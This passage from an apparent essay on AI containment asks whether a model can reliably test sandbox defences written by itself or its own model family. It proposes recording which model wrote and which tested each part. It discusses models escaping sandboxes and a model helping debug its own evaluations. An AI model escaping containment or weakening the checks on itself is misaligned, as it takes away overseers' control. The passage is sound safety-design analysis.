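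Continual testing has an advantage over an ordinary code review, because a model that escapes its sandbox has demonstrated a flaw, and nobody has to judge whether its argument is convincing. But a model that tests containment it also wrote may never try an escape route it overlooked while writing it. None of the measures described above would by itself prevent this, since a safety case, a review and a continual test can all rely on the same model.

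A tester from the same model family could still be useful. In Blain and Noiseux's experiment, models recognized most of their own vulnerable programs when asked to review them. The greater risk is treating a failed escape attempt as independent evidence of safety. Anthropic's disclosure that Claude Opus 4.6 helped debug its own evaluations raises much the same problem.

A developer could reduce the uncertainty by recording which model wrote each part of the containment and which model tested it. If models found flaws in their own family's code less often than equally capable models from other families did, the developer would have evidence for using different families to write and test the containment. The records would also show which parts had not been tested by a different model from the one that wrote them.
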